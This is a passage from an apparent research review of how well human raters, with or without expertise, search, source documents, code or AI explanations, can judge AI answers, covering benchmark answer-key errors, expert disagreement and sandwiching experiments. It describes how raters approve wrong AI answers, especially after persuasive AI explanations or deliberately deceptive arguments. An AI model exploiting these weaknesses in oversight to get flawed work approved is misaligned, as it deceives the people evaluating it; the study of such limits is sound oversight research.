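Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard questions from many fields, was checked less thoroughly. Its reviewers did not have to verify a solution in full if that would take more than five minutes, according to *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025). This limit probably let some wrong reference answers through. The organisers later offered rewards for reports of errors and recruited university students to solve a sample of questions in full.

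Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) rechecked the whole set in *HLE-Verified*, using outside experts and repeated attempts by AI models, with their own experts making the final decision.

| Result | Questions | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Verified without changes | 668 | 27% |
| Revised, then verified | 1,143 | 46% |
| Still uncertain | 689 | 28% |

The share of original answers that were incorrect may be lower than 73%, because a revision may have changed only the wording of the question. A question also counts as uncertain if experts disagreed about it or the team lacked the necessary specialist. Still, the faults affected scores. Eight leading AI models scored 7 to 10 points higher on average on the new version, and 30 to 40 points higher on questions whose statement or answer had been wrong.

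Those gains are slightly circular. AI models helped identify suspicious questions and suggest repairs, so the corrected answers may lean towards the answers that models tend to give. Zhai and colleagues also work for Alibaba, which develops its own models. But experts made the final decisions, and these problems seem unlikely to explain most of a 30-point rise.

Error rates vary a lot between sets. The research group Epoch AI maintains FrontierMath, a collection of very difficult mathematics problems. Its *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* reports a known rate of uncorrected errors of 2% and uses 10% as a cautious assumption. Libnanews' *Medical Diagnosis* reports that clinicians who reviewed 71 of the emergency cases behind the Microsoft study corrected 13 of the reference diagnoses, or 18%.

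In TheoPhysEval, GPT-6 Astra was more accurate than the original answer key. Chandra and colleagues asked specialists for problems with known solutions, and at first they marked Astra wrong on several more problems than the one it finally missed. When they went back to the specialists, every one of the specialists' solutions to those other problems turned out to contain a subtle error, and Astra's answers matched the corrected solutions.

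These experts were working without a time limit on problems they had chosen in their own specialities, yet they found their mistakes only because a model disagreed with them. This kind of check misses mistakes that the expert and the model share, because nothing prompts anyone to look again.

If the answer key marks a correct answer as wrong, a rater who approves that answer is counted as making a false approval. Better raters make fewer real errors, so mistakes in the key account for a larger share of their apparent errors.

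### Models that outscore the experts

AI models now get nearly all of GPQA Diamond right. Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* (2026) lists a top score of 95.45% as of September 2026, and the company no longer runs the test on new models. The highest score in LLM Reference's *GPQA* table is 96.4%, from Epoch AI's October test of Google's Gemini 4. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) had already called GPQA clearly saturated in May.

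These scores are far above the experts' 65% or 74%. The comparison is imperfect because the experts' figures cover the whole pool of questions, while Diamond leaves out many of the doubtful ones. A new group of experts might well beat 74% on Diamond, but they would have almost no room to beat a model score of 96%.

High scores are also indirect evidence that Diamond's answer key is mostly sound, since models would be unlikely to score well against a key full of random errors. This evidence isn't conclusive, because a capable model can sometimes work out the intended answer to a confused question, as the physicist did with the quantum question. GPQA has also been public since 2023, so models may have seen the answers in training.

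Saturation makes GPQA much less useful for sandwiching experiments, because today's best models no longer score between non-experts and experts. Researchers can still grade non-experts against the answer key, but they can no longer assume that the key is more reliable than the model they are evaluating.

A model that scores 96.4% on 198 questions also gets only about seven wrong, which is too few to reliably estimate how often raters approve wrong answers, however many raters take part. If two of those seven answers are actually correct and the key is wrong, a rater with perfect judgement would appear to approve 29% of wrong answers.

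Researchers can get around this by using an older or weaker model that still makes many mistakes, or by telling a strong model to argue for a wrong option, much as the QuALITY debate experiments paid writers to do. Both methods produce enough wrong answers, but a weak model's mistakes may be cruder than a current model's, and an argument written to deceive may not resemble an unintentional error.

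The original search condition is also hard to repeat. A non-expert who searches for a Diamond question online today may find the published answer or an AI-written one, so the 34% figure measures what people could do with the web of 2023.

### From answering to judging

Neither GPQA's non-experts nor the physicians judged an AI's answer. TheoPhysEval and Humanity's Last Exam use human experts only to write and check questions. Estimating approval accuracy from any of these results therefore requires assuming how raters would use what they know.

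The simplest assumption is that a rater works out their own answer and approves the AI's only if it matches. A non-expert who is right 34% of the time would then approve 34% of correct answers. If their wrong choices are spread evenly over the three wrong options, they would approve 22% of wrong answers. The difference, T − F, is 12 points. Under these assumptions, it always equals the rater's score corrected for guessing. For an expert who is right 65% of the time, the difference is 53 points.

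However, wrong choices are unlikely to be spread evenly across the wrong options. GPQA's question writers designed these options to be tempting, and the rater and the model may choose the same one. In the extreme case, every non-expert who gets a question wrong picks the same wrong option as the model. The rater would then approve 66% of wrong answers and only 34% of correct ones, so a wrong answer would be more likely to be rewarded than a correct one.

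However, raters usually see an explanation with an AI's answer, whereas GPQA's non-experts had none. An explanation can point to the fact that matters, and a non-expert may be able to confirm a step they could never have thought of. There is slight evidence for this in GPQA, where some experts recognised their own mistakes once they knew the intended answer. But experts are best placed to do that, and a fluent explanation of a wrong answer could just as easily persuade a non-expert.

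Testing this requires finished solutions, some right and some wrong, for people to judge, and *FindTheFlaws* provides them for 191 Diamond questions. Where possible, experts edited the flawed solutions so the errors were subtle enough to deceive someone with limited training in the field. For 19 questions they changed the answer options, most often because they could not construct a good enough deceptive argument for any of the existing wrong ones. So even when a question is too hard for most non-experts to answer, an expert may find none of its wrong answers easy to defend.

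## Expertise when checking a finished answer

A domain expert may catch a wrong answer because they already know the right one, or because they know where such answers tend to go wrong. Suppose an AI answer on tenancy law gives a landlord's notice period as one month. A housing lawyer who knows the law requires two can reject it without reading the rest. A lawyer who has forgotten the figure may still remember that it depends on when the tenancy began, and see that the answer doesn't include a date.

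### Two ways to catch a wrong answer

Suppose a rater knows the answer to a share *k* of questions, and on those approves only answers that match. On the other questions the rater looks for errors, and rejects a share *d* of wrong answers and a share *f* of correct ones. Then:

F = (1 − k)(1 − d)

T − F = k + (1 − k)(d − f)

A rater with k = 0.3, d = 0.5 and f = 0.1 approves 35% of wrong answers, and T − F is 58 points. Knowing more answers or getting better at spotting errors improves both figures, but becoming more suspicious improves only the first. If this rater starts to reject 70% of wrong answers and 30% of correct ones on the questions they can't answer, the false approval rate falls to 21%, but T − F stays at 58 points. If a study reports only how many errors people found, readers can't tell whether those people were better at spotting errors or just more suspicious.

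An expert's own answer helps them check an AI's only if it is right, and GPQA's experts answered just 65% of questions correctly when unaided. An AI answer that repeats an expert's own mistake will look correct to them. *How Spatial Biologists Direct and Verify AI-Assisted Analyses* (Hugie, Irger and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Rosbach and colleagues in which pathology experts gave more weight to wrong AI estimates when these matched their own initial errors.

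Much of what AI models write has no single right answer for a rater to know. A sentence can have many good translations, and a theorem can have many proofs. In these cases, expertise must help mainly because experts know where to look. Hugie and colleagues watched ten biologists use an AI agent to analyse their own tissue images. A result from such an analysis, such as immune cells gathering around a tumour, is only as reliable as the software's outlines of the individual cells. All ten went back to the images to check the agent's work.

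Finding an error may also be harder than confirming one that someone else has pointed out. Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, tested this on an AI model. When judging whole solutions to research-level mathematics problems, the model rated a wrong solution as more suspect than a right one 68% of the time. When judging one proposed error at a time, it rated a fatal error above a minor or imaginary one 90% of the time. The two figures come from different sets of cases, and people may differ from the model. If people show the same gap, non-experts may be able to confirm many errors that only an expert would have found.

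### What professional translators find

*Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (Popov, Negodin and colleagues, 2026) compared how raters with different qualifications judged English-to-Russian translations that the Conference on Machine Translation had already evaluated in its 2024 annual comparison of translation systems. The study used 497 passages, each with seven machine translations and one human translation.

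The experts were 13 professional translators with degrees in linguistics or translation. All had passed an interview and a practical test in which they corrected translations and checked facts. They then trained on RATE, a new marking scheme in which the rater marks each error, gives it a category and a severity from 1 to 5, and scores the whole passage for accuracy and fluency.

Popov and colleagues also recruited a larger group of in-house evaluators. They were native Russian speakers with proven advanced English, but they didn't need a degree or translation experience. They used nearly the same scheme as the campaign's own raters, who mark errors as major or minor and give an overall score from 0 to 100.

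| Per translated passage | Campaign raters | In-house evaluators | Professional translators |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Median time | 34 seconds | 2.46 minutes | 6.31 minutes |
| Errors marked | 0.65 | 3.34 | 4.66 |
| Major errors | 0.22 | 1.68 | 1.74 |
| Minor errors | 0.43 | 1.66 | 2.59 |
| Negligible issues | – | – | 0.33 |

The in-house evaluators marked five times as many errors as the campaign raters, although the scheme barely changed. Popov and colleagues conclude that the choice of raters may matter even more than the choice of scheme. That seems right, but the in-house evaluators also took more than four times as long, so it is unclear how much of the difference came from their skill and how much from the extra time.

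Time could account for most of the difference. Dividing the average number of errors by the median time gives about 1.1 errors a minute for the campaign raters and 1.4 for the in-house evaluators. If the campaign raters had kept up their pace for the in-house median of 2.46 minutes, they would have marked about 2.8 errors, close to the in-house average of 3.34. But they might well have slowed down, since raters find the easiest errors first.

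Knowledge could also account for the extra time. A person who notices more errors needs longer to mark them, and may keep reading because there is more to find. If so, giving the campaign raters two more minutes would achieve little. The in-house evaluators also had extra guidance, with examples of major and minor errors in English-to-Russian translation, which may have led them to mark things that the campaign raters would have left unmarked.

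To separate the effects of knowledge and time, a study would have to give both groups the same time limits, ideally one short and one long. Popov and colleagues also did not have the same people use every scheme, because skilled raters cost too much.

The professionals took more than twice as long as the in-house evaluators and marked 40% more errors. Nearly all the increase was in minor errors and negligible issues. They marked 1.74 major errors per passage, against 1.68 for the in-house evaluators. This comparison is slightly imprecise, because the professionals' major errors are those they rated 4 or 5 for severity. Still, the extra qualifications and four extra minutes may have made little difference for a rater who only has to approve or reject a translation.

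The campaign raters marked an average of 0.22 major errors per passage, so they found a major error in at most 22% of passages. If they had approved every translation in which they found no major error, they would have approved at least 78%.

### Whether more marks mean more true errors

All this assumes that the extra marks are real errors. Popov and colleagues compared where the groups placed their marks. The professionals had marked 90% of what the campaign raters marked, while the campaign raters had marked only 21% of what the professionals did. They take this to mean that the professionals found the same errors and many more.

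The 90% is less impressive than it looks, because a passage in which the campaign raters marked nothing counts as full coverage. They averaged 0.65 marks per passage, so at least 35% of passages had none. If the 90% is a simple average over passages, the professionals covered at most 85% of the marks in the others. An automatic checker built on GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, covered 85% by the measure that gave the professionals 90%. The few errors that campaign raters mark are probably the obvious ones.

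Even raters with the same training often disagree about what is an error. When Popov and colleagues had three in-house evaluators mark every passage, the marks of any two overlapped by 59% on average. If only one of the two marked something, either the other missed an error or the first objected to something acceptable. Popov and colleagues acknowledge that they can't objectively measure the quality of the marking, so they rely on indirect signs such as how they selected the raters, how long the raters took, and how far their marks overlap.

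The professionals' scores separated the eight sets of translations into seven significantly different groups, while the campaign raters' overall scores separated them into only two. This suggests that the professionals' marks weren't random, since random marks would fall equally on good and bad translations. But a consistent taste could also produce this separation. Of the 4.66 marks per passage, 1.96 were about fluency, where good translators can reasonably differ, and 1.16 were about mistranslations.

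Experts sometimes mark fewer items than non-experts. In *How Annotation Trains Annotators*, Markiewicz, Bajcar and colleagues (2026) had 25 people label the social influence techniques in invented dialogues. Psychologists and communication experts at first marked an average of 2.06 techniques per dialogue, while teachers, parents and adolescents marked 2.68. After practice, the experts' average rose to 2.29 and the others' fell to 2.51. When listing the possible consequences of giving in, the experts went from 2.28 to 3.27 and the others hardly changed. The study had no reference answers, so Markiewicz and colleagues don't count an increase in itself as an improvement.

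When marked errors are checked independently, the share that prove real varies widely. In May 2025, *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* tested AI models on 83 published papers with known serious errors, and at most 6.1% of the mistakes a model reported matched a known one. (Some of the others may have been real mistakes that nobody had listed.) Later that year, *To Err Is Human* had human experts review 316 possible mistakes that a checker built on GPT-5 had found in AI papers, and they confirmed 263, or 83%. That study looked only for objective mistakes, such as errors in formulas and calculations. The share for professional translators is probably much closer to 83% than to 6.1%, but the RATE study can't confirm this. Planting known errors in some of the passages would have let researchers count how many each group caught.

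### Expertise that raters claim for themselves

Popov and colleagues tested their translators before hiring them. Asking people what they know is much easier than testing them, but their answers can be unreliable.

In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?*, Hartmann (2026) asked 73 people to decide whether each use of "they" in a set of Reddit comments meant several people, one particular person, or nobody in particular, as in "any expert worth their salt". Everyone read the same explanation and labelled 48 comments in about an hour. As with GPQA, participants gave their own answers and had no AI answer to approve.

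Of the 73 participants, 41 were crowdworkers who had listed "English language" among their skills on the recruitment site Prolific, and they got 68.5% right. Another 25 crowdworkers, who hadn't listed it, got 69.0%. Seven students, whom Hartmann recruited locally because they had done well in linguistics classes, got 80.8%. After correction for guessing among three options, both groups of crowdworkers scored about 53% and the students about 71%. Unlike the students, the crowdworkers were all native English speakers.

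Claiming expertise made no difference here, but this is weak evidence about the value of knowing linguistics. Hartmann suspects that "English language" didn't make people think of linguistics, and someone who writes well but knows no linguistics could honestly have ticked it.

The students' lead is weaker evidence than it looks. With only seven students, the lead was not statistically significant (p = 0.104). Two of them had taken a course on gender and sexuality in English, which is close to the topic. The reference answers were also Hartmann's own, though a colleague's labels closely matched them. Students from the same university may have been more used to drawing the distinctions his way.

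The raters' knowledge of grammar lowered their scores in one respect. The instructions said that words such as "everyone" and "no one" count as plural, but many raters labelled them as referring to no particular person, which arguably fits the rest of the instructions better. Hartmann has since revised the scheme. Counting those answers as correct would raise the best raters' score by only about one point. But raters who know a subject may reject a rule that others would apply, and a study will count that as an error even when the rule is wrong.

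Choosing raters by testing them seems to work better than relying on their own claims of expertise. Hartmann took the students and the self-described experts, removed those who scored below chance on comments that needed extra context, and kept the more accurate half of the rest. The 20 who remained, 18 of them crowdworkers, averaged 78.5% accuracy. That average is somewhat inflated, because Hartmann chose people partly for their scores on the same comments, and some of them will have scored well by luck. A separate qualifying test, like the one Pang and colleagues gave their QuALITY raters, avoids this problem.

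### How often experts agree

People with real expertise also disagree with each other, and how often they do so limits how accurate they can be.

In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) gave 45 scientists a task similar to approving answers. The scientists were shown 2,960 criticisms, some written by human reviewers and some by AI models, of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. They judged whether each criticism was correct and, if so, whether it mattered. Each scientist assessed criticisms of papers in their own subfield.

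When two scientists judged the same criticism, they agreed on whether it was correct 85.8% of the time. But most of the criticisms were sound, so the scientists would often have agreed by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this and runs from 0 for chance agreement to 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.28. Both figures are consistent with the scientists calling about 89% of criticisms correct, since two people who each approve 89% at random would agree about 80% of the time.

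Kappa also gives a rough idea of how accurate each expert is. If two experts have the same T and F and make their mistakes independently, the covariance of their verdicts is p(1 − p)(T − F)². Dividing by the variance of one expert's verdicts gives

kappa = (T − F)² × p(1 − p) / (a(1 − a))

which is the square of each expert's correlation with correctness. A kappa of 0.28 therefore implies a correlation of about 0.53. That is better than the 0.42 of the stricter rater B in the earlier example, but a long way from 1. If experts tend to make the same mistakes, the true correlation is lower still, because some of their agreement is agreement on wrong verdicts.

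The scientists agreed 59.9% of the time on whether a correct criticism mattered. Agreement was lower partly because there were three options instead of two, but the question is also vaguer.

Agreement can be far lower when experts rate the overall quality of an AI answer. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three psychiatrists rate 360 AI replies to invented messages about mental health. The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is 1 if the raters give identical scores and close to 0 if their scores for the same reply are no more alike than their scores for different replies. It ranged from 0.087 to 0.295 across the qualities the psychiatrists rated. They disagreed most about replies on suicide and self-harm.

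The psychiatrists disagreed because they had different priorities, not because they were careless. Some were consistently harsher than others. In interviews, one said they put safety first, another cared most about keeping the person engaged, and a third gave more weight to culture. Adding more raters would average these views without settling which is right. Such replies may have no reference answer, in which case approval accuracy has no clear meaning.

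Smaller studies of medical and business work also found wide disagreement. In *MedSkillAudit* (2026), two experts assessed 75 "skills" (instruction packages for AI agents that do medical research) and gave the same rank to only 28. In *Skill-Augmented AI Agents for Medical Research Analysis* (2026), two experts rated analyses of lung cancer data that AI agents produced with and without a skill. Their ratings of the same analysis differed by 0.67 points on average, while the skill changed the average rating by only 0.39 points. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) had three trained graders mark AI answers to business school cases. On one case their scores ranged from 0% to 100%, partly because each grader had written their own marking scheme.

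Experts agree more when the questions are narrower. In *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026), two experts applied other people's written standards for classifying sources. Krippendorff's alpha, another measure on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance, was 0.83 for the type of source and 0.69 for a second standard. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), experts appraised published cancer research. They all gave different answers on 7.7% of the multiple-choice items and 19.8% of the rating-scale items.

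A good written standard does not always solve the problem. Jafari's psychiatrists also had one, along with shared instructions, and still disagreed. A standard probably helps most when experts share a goal and differ only in how they read the question.

### Eleven mathematics preprints

Experts should find it easier to agree in mathematics, where a step in a proof either follows or doesn't, but mistakes are still easy to miss. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) reports that an AI checker called OSVerify found a nontrivial mistake in each of eleven preprints from OpenAI, all of which claimed progress on a central problem. OpenAI's internal review had missed them. Human experts confirmed the mistakes, and the main conclusions survived revision.

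Liu helped develop OSVerify, the system Nie and colleagues describe. One part goes through a proof in sections and flags possible errors, and the other classifies each one as imaginary, minor or serious enough to invalidate the proof.

The eleven preprints are weaker evidence about human experts than they may seem. According to Nie and colleagues, it was OpenAI's internal models that overlooked the mistakes, so the case doesn't show how often a mathematician reading the same pages would have missed them. There is more direct evidence from three mathematicians, including Liu, who used AI to prove the Manin constant conjecture, a problem in number theory that had been open for more than 50 years. Both human readers and twelve rounds of AI checks missed a mistake in an early draft. OSVerify found it and suggested repairs for the three places it affected.

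A rater should have approved the eleven preprints if the question was whether the main result is true, but not if it was whether the proof is sound as written. An expert who already knew that the result was true would have had no advantage in judging the proof, and might even have read it less carefully. If raters approve true conclusions with faulty proofs, training a model on their approvals will do little to improve its proofs.

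Some mistakes in a proof are more serious. Liu describes another AI-assisted manuscript in which OSVerify found a major error. An AI model repaired the proof, and three more AI reviews found nothing wrong. OSVerify then found a second error, which invalidated the proof.

In all these cases, a checker pointed to a specific step, so the experts did not have to search the whole proof for mistakes. This saves less expert time when the checker raises more false alarms for each real error.

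## Web search, source documents and code execution as checking tools

Most raters have only general tools, such as a search engine, a source document or a way to run code. Unlike a mathematician checking a proof with a flagged step, they must decide for themselves which part of an answer to check.

### What each tool can reveal

Search supplies facts that the rater lacks. If an AI answer gives a landlord's notice period as one month, a doctor rating it can look up the rule and find that it is two months. This works well when a reliable page clearly states the fact and the rater thinks to look for it. Search is much less useful when the answer leaves something out, because nothing in the answer prompts the rater to look for what is missing. It also does little to reveal bad reasoning from true facts.

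Search results can also mislead raters. In the experiment reported in *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026), one question was which country has the most forest per person. The right answer was Suriname while the experiment ran and Guyana soon afterwards, so a rater who found a newer page could reject an answer that the study counted as correct. Yazan and colleagues also cite five experiments by Aslett and colleagues (2024), in which searching online made people 18–22% more likely to rate false or misleading news articles as true.

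A rater with the source document can check a claim against it and catch an invented finding, a changed number or a misquotation, but not an error in the source itself. To confirm that a long document doesn't contain something, the rater may have to read all of it.

Running code shows what a program does on the inputs someone chooses. Suppose an AI model writes a function that treats every year divisible by four as a leap year. The function is right for every year from 1901 to 2099, so a rater who tries the current year and their birth year will probably find nothing wrong. It fails on 1900, because a century year is a leap year only if divisible by 400.

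If a share *q* of inputs produce wrong results, the chance that *n* random tests expose the fault is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

The leap-year function is wrong for three years in every 400. Ten random tests would expose the error 7% of the time, and a hundred would expose it 53% of the time. Someone who knows the calendar rule can expose it with one test. This is one reason programmers who can run tests still approve some faulty programs.

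Someone who can write a correct program can't necessarily show that a wrong one is wrong. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) cites work by Sinha and colleagues in which AI models often failed to do this for subtly wrong programs, even when they could solve the same problem from scratch. People may be better or worse at this than the models were.

### Twenty minutes of research per question

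Recchia and colleagues tested web search as a checking tool. They paid 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom to work through 48 two-option questions over several weeks. Twelve questions each covered contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation into Lojban, an invented language. The law and surgery questions came from exam guides and a textbook, and the researchers reworded them until a Google search no longer found the originals. Experts then made sure each question still had one clear answer.

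For each question, the freelancers moved a slider to show how likely they thought each option was. They moved it again after reading an answer with reasoning from GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, and a final time after researching the question online for about 20 minutes. They recorded their screens during the research and weren't allowed to use AI tools. They knew that most, but not all, of the AI's answers were right. The actual rate was 75% in each field.

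About half of the freelancers, chosen at random, also saw six research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. Another ten people, outside the randomised comparison, answered the same questions using search alone.

| Condition | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation between people |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI answer, then search | 74% | 4 points |
| AI answer and research guidance, then search | 73% | 6 points |
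| Search alone | 73% | 12 points |
| Accepting every AI answer | 75% | – |

A freelancer who accepted every AI answer without doing any research would have got 36 of the 48 questions right, slightly more than the average for either group. The freelancers must therefore have rejected about as many correct answers as wrong ones.

The research may still have been useful, because two raters with the same accuracy can differ greatly in T − F. The freelancers showed some ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Between their first and last slider settings, they moved further towards the AI's answer when it was right than when it was wrong.

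The ten people with search alone give a rough idea of how much search adds, which GPQA did not provide. Before seeing the AI's answer or doing research, people in the main experiment did only slightly better than a coin toss. If the ten started from a similar level, their research added about 20 percentage points. But the group was small and its scores varied widely, so the true average for such people could plausibly be anywhere from about 64% to 82%.

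Two of the ten scored 90% and 88%, better than all 106 freelancers. Another two scored 50% and 58%, lower than 98% of the freelancers. If everyone had the same 73% chance of getting each question right, luck alone would give a standard deviation of about 6 points, half the group's actual standard deviation, so some of these people were probably much better at this kind of research than others.

Among researchers who saw the AI's answer and had no guidance, the standard deviation was only 4 points, less than chance would produce if every question were equally hard. This would make sense if most of them usually ended up with the AI's answer, because they would then be right and wrong on the same questions. The AI's answers may have helped the weakest researchers and held back the strongest, but the numbers don't support a firm claim.

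It isn't clear what the two best researchers did differently. Recchia and colleagues trained an AI model on 72 of the pair's recorded research sessions, hoping it would learn to judge answers as they did, but the model did no better than when asked the questions directly.

### Why research raised confidence in wrong answers

On average, the freelancers were more confident in the AI's answer after their research than just after reading it, even when the answer was wrong. Their average confidence also rose in the second of the study's two waves, which offered a $15 bonus for each correct answer on 45 of the questions.

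A rater can reasonably become more confident in a wrong answer. Suppose each answer makes six claims, and wrong answers contain exactly one false claim. A rater who starts out 75% confident and confirms two claims chosen at random should become about 82% confident, since two random checks would miss the false claim in a wrong answer two thirds of the time. The other third of the time, the rater would find the false claim and reject the answer. A careful rater's average confidence across all the wrong answers should therefore fall. Since the freelancers' average confidence in wrong answers rose, they must have missed errors, read too much into weak support, or found misleading pages.

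Recchia and colleagues suggest confirmation bias as an explanation. This is the tendency to look for and favour information that fits what a person already believes. Someone who expects the AI to be right may treat evidence for any of its claims as evidence for its conclusion.

One of the Lojban questions shows how easily this could happen. It asked for the better translation of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry", and the two options differed in a single word, *klaku* or *krixa*. GPT-4 translated the whole sentence piece by piece and chose *klaku*. Two of its six suggested research questions were about words that appear in both options. A freelancer who looked those words up might well find that GPT-4 had translated them correctly, but that would be no reason to prefer either option.

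The guidance was often poor, which could also explain why it didn't improve accuracy. Experts reviewed the guidance for the 12 questions that GPT-4 got wrong and thought that only 28 of the 72 suggestions were likely to help a non-expert. For Lojban, it was four of 18. But people without guidance also became more confident in wrong answers. In the first wave, the guided group did slightly worse than the other group, 72% against 74%. The difference disappeared in the second wave, but it is hard to say why, because that wave had new bonuses and instructions as well as fewer people.

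Twenty minutes may have been too short for someone to learn enough law or surgery to recognise a mistake. But people in the second wave were explicitly allowed to take longer, and few did. Like many of the QuALITY raters, most stopped for reasons other than the time limit. They may have thought they had found the answer, or that more searching wouldn't help.

Lack of knowledge seems a likely part of the explanation, although self-reported experience in medicine, law or invented languages had no significant effect on the results. Of the 116 participants, including the ten with search alone, only 16 reported experience in medicine, ten in law and three in learning an invented language. The analysis also measured the effect of each kind of experience across all 48 questions, so a medical student might have done much better on the 12 surgery questions without standing out overall.

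A clearer test of confirmation bias would have some people do their research before seeing the AI's answer. The group with search alone comes close, but its members never saw the AI's answer, so they lacked a useful source of information as well as a possible source of bias.

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) found that, on questions where an AI model had low confidence, people who saw its suggestions adopted 77% of the right ones and 61% of the wrong ones. These people gained only where the model was right, a pattern that did not appear among people who instead answered smaller parts of the questions without seeing the model's answers. This difference would be expected if seeing the AI's answer first is a problem, but splitting up the questions may have helped in other ways.

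### Full documents, retrieved passages and AI explanations

In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) studied what happens when raters get evidence without having to search for it. They asked 80 crowdworkers to judge whether claims based on Wikipedia were true. Other people had written the claims to be deceptive, though half were true. Some crowdworkers saw only the claim, some also saw ten Wikipedia paragraphs that a retrieval program had selected, and others saw an explanation that ChatGPT had written from those paragraphs.

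People scored 59% with the claim alone, 73% with the paragraphs and 74% with ChatGPT's explanation. The explanation also cut the time per claim from about two and a half minutes to one. But when ChatGPT's verdict was wrong, people who read its explanation scored only 35%, compared with 54% for those who read the paragraphs and 49% for those who saw neither. Giving people both the paragraphs and the explanation worked no better overall than the paragraphs alone.

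For almost a fifth of the claims, the ten retrieved paragraphs didn't contain all the evidence needed, so even a perfect reader might have had to guess.

ChatGPT has improved greatly since 2023, but a more recent experiment found a similar problem. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) had 162 people check answers to questions such as where a study took place or what it found, which an AI system had supposedly extracted from three articles about threatened animals. About 30% of the answers were wrong. One group had the full article as a PDF, another saw the three paragraphs that shared the most relevant words with the answer, and a third saw an AI-written explanation.

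Irons and colleagues reported each group's accuracy and approval rate, which are enough to calculate T and F. Subtracting the formula for approval accuracy from the one for the approval rate, *a*, leaves

a − approval accuracy = (1 − p)(2F − 1)

With p at about 0.7, this gives F, and T follows from the approval rate.

| | Full article | Retrieved paragraphs | AI explanation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
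| Time per answer | 45.8 seconds | 33.0 seconds | 25.4 seconds |
| Approval accuracy | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Answers approved | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Correct answers approved (T), calculated | 91% | 84% | 98% |
| Wrong answers approved (F), calculated | 26% | 19% | 59% |
| T − F | 65 points | 65 points | 39 points |

The differences in overall accuracy were not statistically significant, but people given the AI explanation caught only about 41% of the wrong answers, compared with 74% for those given the full article and 81% for those given the paragraphs. The paragraphs saved over a quarter of the time without reducing T − F, although they made people more likely to reject correct answers.

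This experiment probably underestimates how useful AI explanations are in general. The researchers told raters that a different AI would check each answer and explain whether it was correct, but they had instructed the model to justify the answer, although it sometimes objected to wrong ones anyway. A model instructed to look for errors might do much better.

Accuracy also depended on the type of answer. For short facts, such as the location of a study, all three groups were about equally accurate. For lists and summaries, people with the full article were significantly more accurate than those with the AI explanation. The paragraph group fell in between, and approved fewer of these answers than people with the full article did. One likely reason is that three paragraphs often can't support every item in a list, so raters can't tell whether an unsupported item is false or appears elsewhere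 in the article.

### Checking the claim that matters

Irons and colleagues excluded articles for which people seemed not to have used the material, so their results describe raters who consult their tools. If only a third of raters opened the article and the rest approved everything, a 74% catch rate among those who opened it would fall to about 25% for the whole group.

Whether people check a chatbot's answers seems to depend heavily on the person. Yazan and colleagues gave 199 people six factual questions, each with a chatbot's answer, and made half the answers wrong. People could use any other source, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited. Some checked every answer and others checked none. People's existing trust in chatbots was a better predictor of whether they checked than the properties of the answer were.

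Participants who consulted another AI system were more accurate, while those who searched the web were not. But people chose their own sources and may have searched most when they were least sure, so this doesn't show that AI is the better checking tool. They also earned £0.10 per question whether or not they were right, which gave them little reason to search carefully.

One way to direct people's attention is to show how uncertain the model is. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, tested this with 192 people and eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. The AI answered four of them incorrectly. Everyone could follow links in the answer or search Google in a panel beside it. One group saw no uncertainty information, another a single score for the whole answer, a third a diagram with a score for each reasoning step, and a fourth the answer with the uncertain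 words highlighted.

The diagram made people check less. Those who saw it followed links on 32% of questions and searched on 25%, compared with 56% and 34% for people who saw no uncertainty information. Highlighting uncertain words didn't significantly change how often people checked, but it raised their agreement with the AI from 67% to 73%. The single score changed neither checking nor agreement, though it made people less confident in their own answers. Accuracy was between 62% and 66% in all four groups, with no significant differences.

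Whether fewer searches is a bad outcome depends on which searches people skipped. People who saw the diagram searched on about 34% of the questions the AI got wrong and 16% of those it got right. The group without uncertainty information searched on about a third of questions overall, with no significant difference between right and wrong answers. The diagram may therefore have mostly removed searches that would only have confirmed a correct answer.

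Even when people checked the answers that contained errors, they often didn't find them. One participant reported carefully verifying information through web searches and being very confident, but got only half of the questions right. Villavicencio and colleagues conclude that prompting people to check isn't enough if they can't understand what they find.

The same problem arises when the checking tool can run code. Thinh, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)*, had 22 people check an article about the film industry against data on 1,724 films. They could use an automated check that wrote and ran code, an AI chat that could also run code, a searchable table and a chart builder. The researchers planted six claims in the article, of which three were true, two were misleading and one couldn't be settled with the data. They designed the claims so that no single tool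 was enough to check them all. Some claims were statistically true but suggested more than the data supported, so a correct calculation would appear to confirm them.

Participants used an average of 3.7 of the four tools, and often built a chart to test the automated check's conclusion. One switched mainly to charts after the automated check gave a wrong verdict. But seven of the 22 never marked a claim as misleading. Two of these looked only at claims the AI had picked out for checking, approved all four, and rated their confidence at 7 out of 7 every time. Thinh and colleagues didn't measure accuracy, so those four verdicts may all have been right, in which case the two participants never tested the misleading claims.

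## An AI assistant as a substitute for time or knowledge

A chat assistant can read a long text in seconds and supply facts the rater doesn't know, so it might make up for a lack of time or knowledge. But it can also be wrong about the things the rater can't judge. Bowman and colleagues tested both uses in the first sandwiching experiment.

### The first sandwiching experiment

The experiment used two sets of four-option questions. One came from MMLU, a collection of practice questions for school, university and professional exams, many of which need specialist knowledge. The other came from QuALITY, with a five-minute limit per question.

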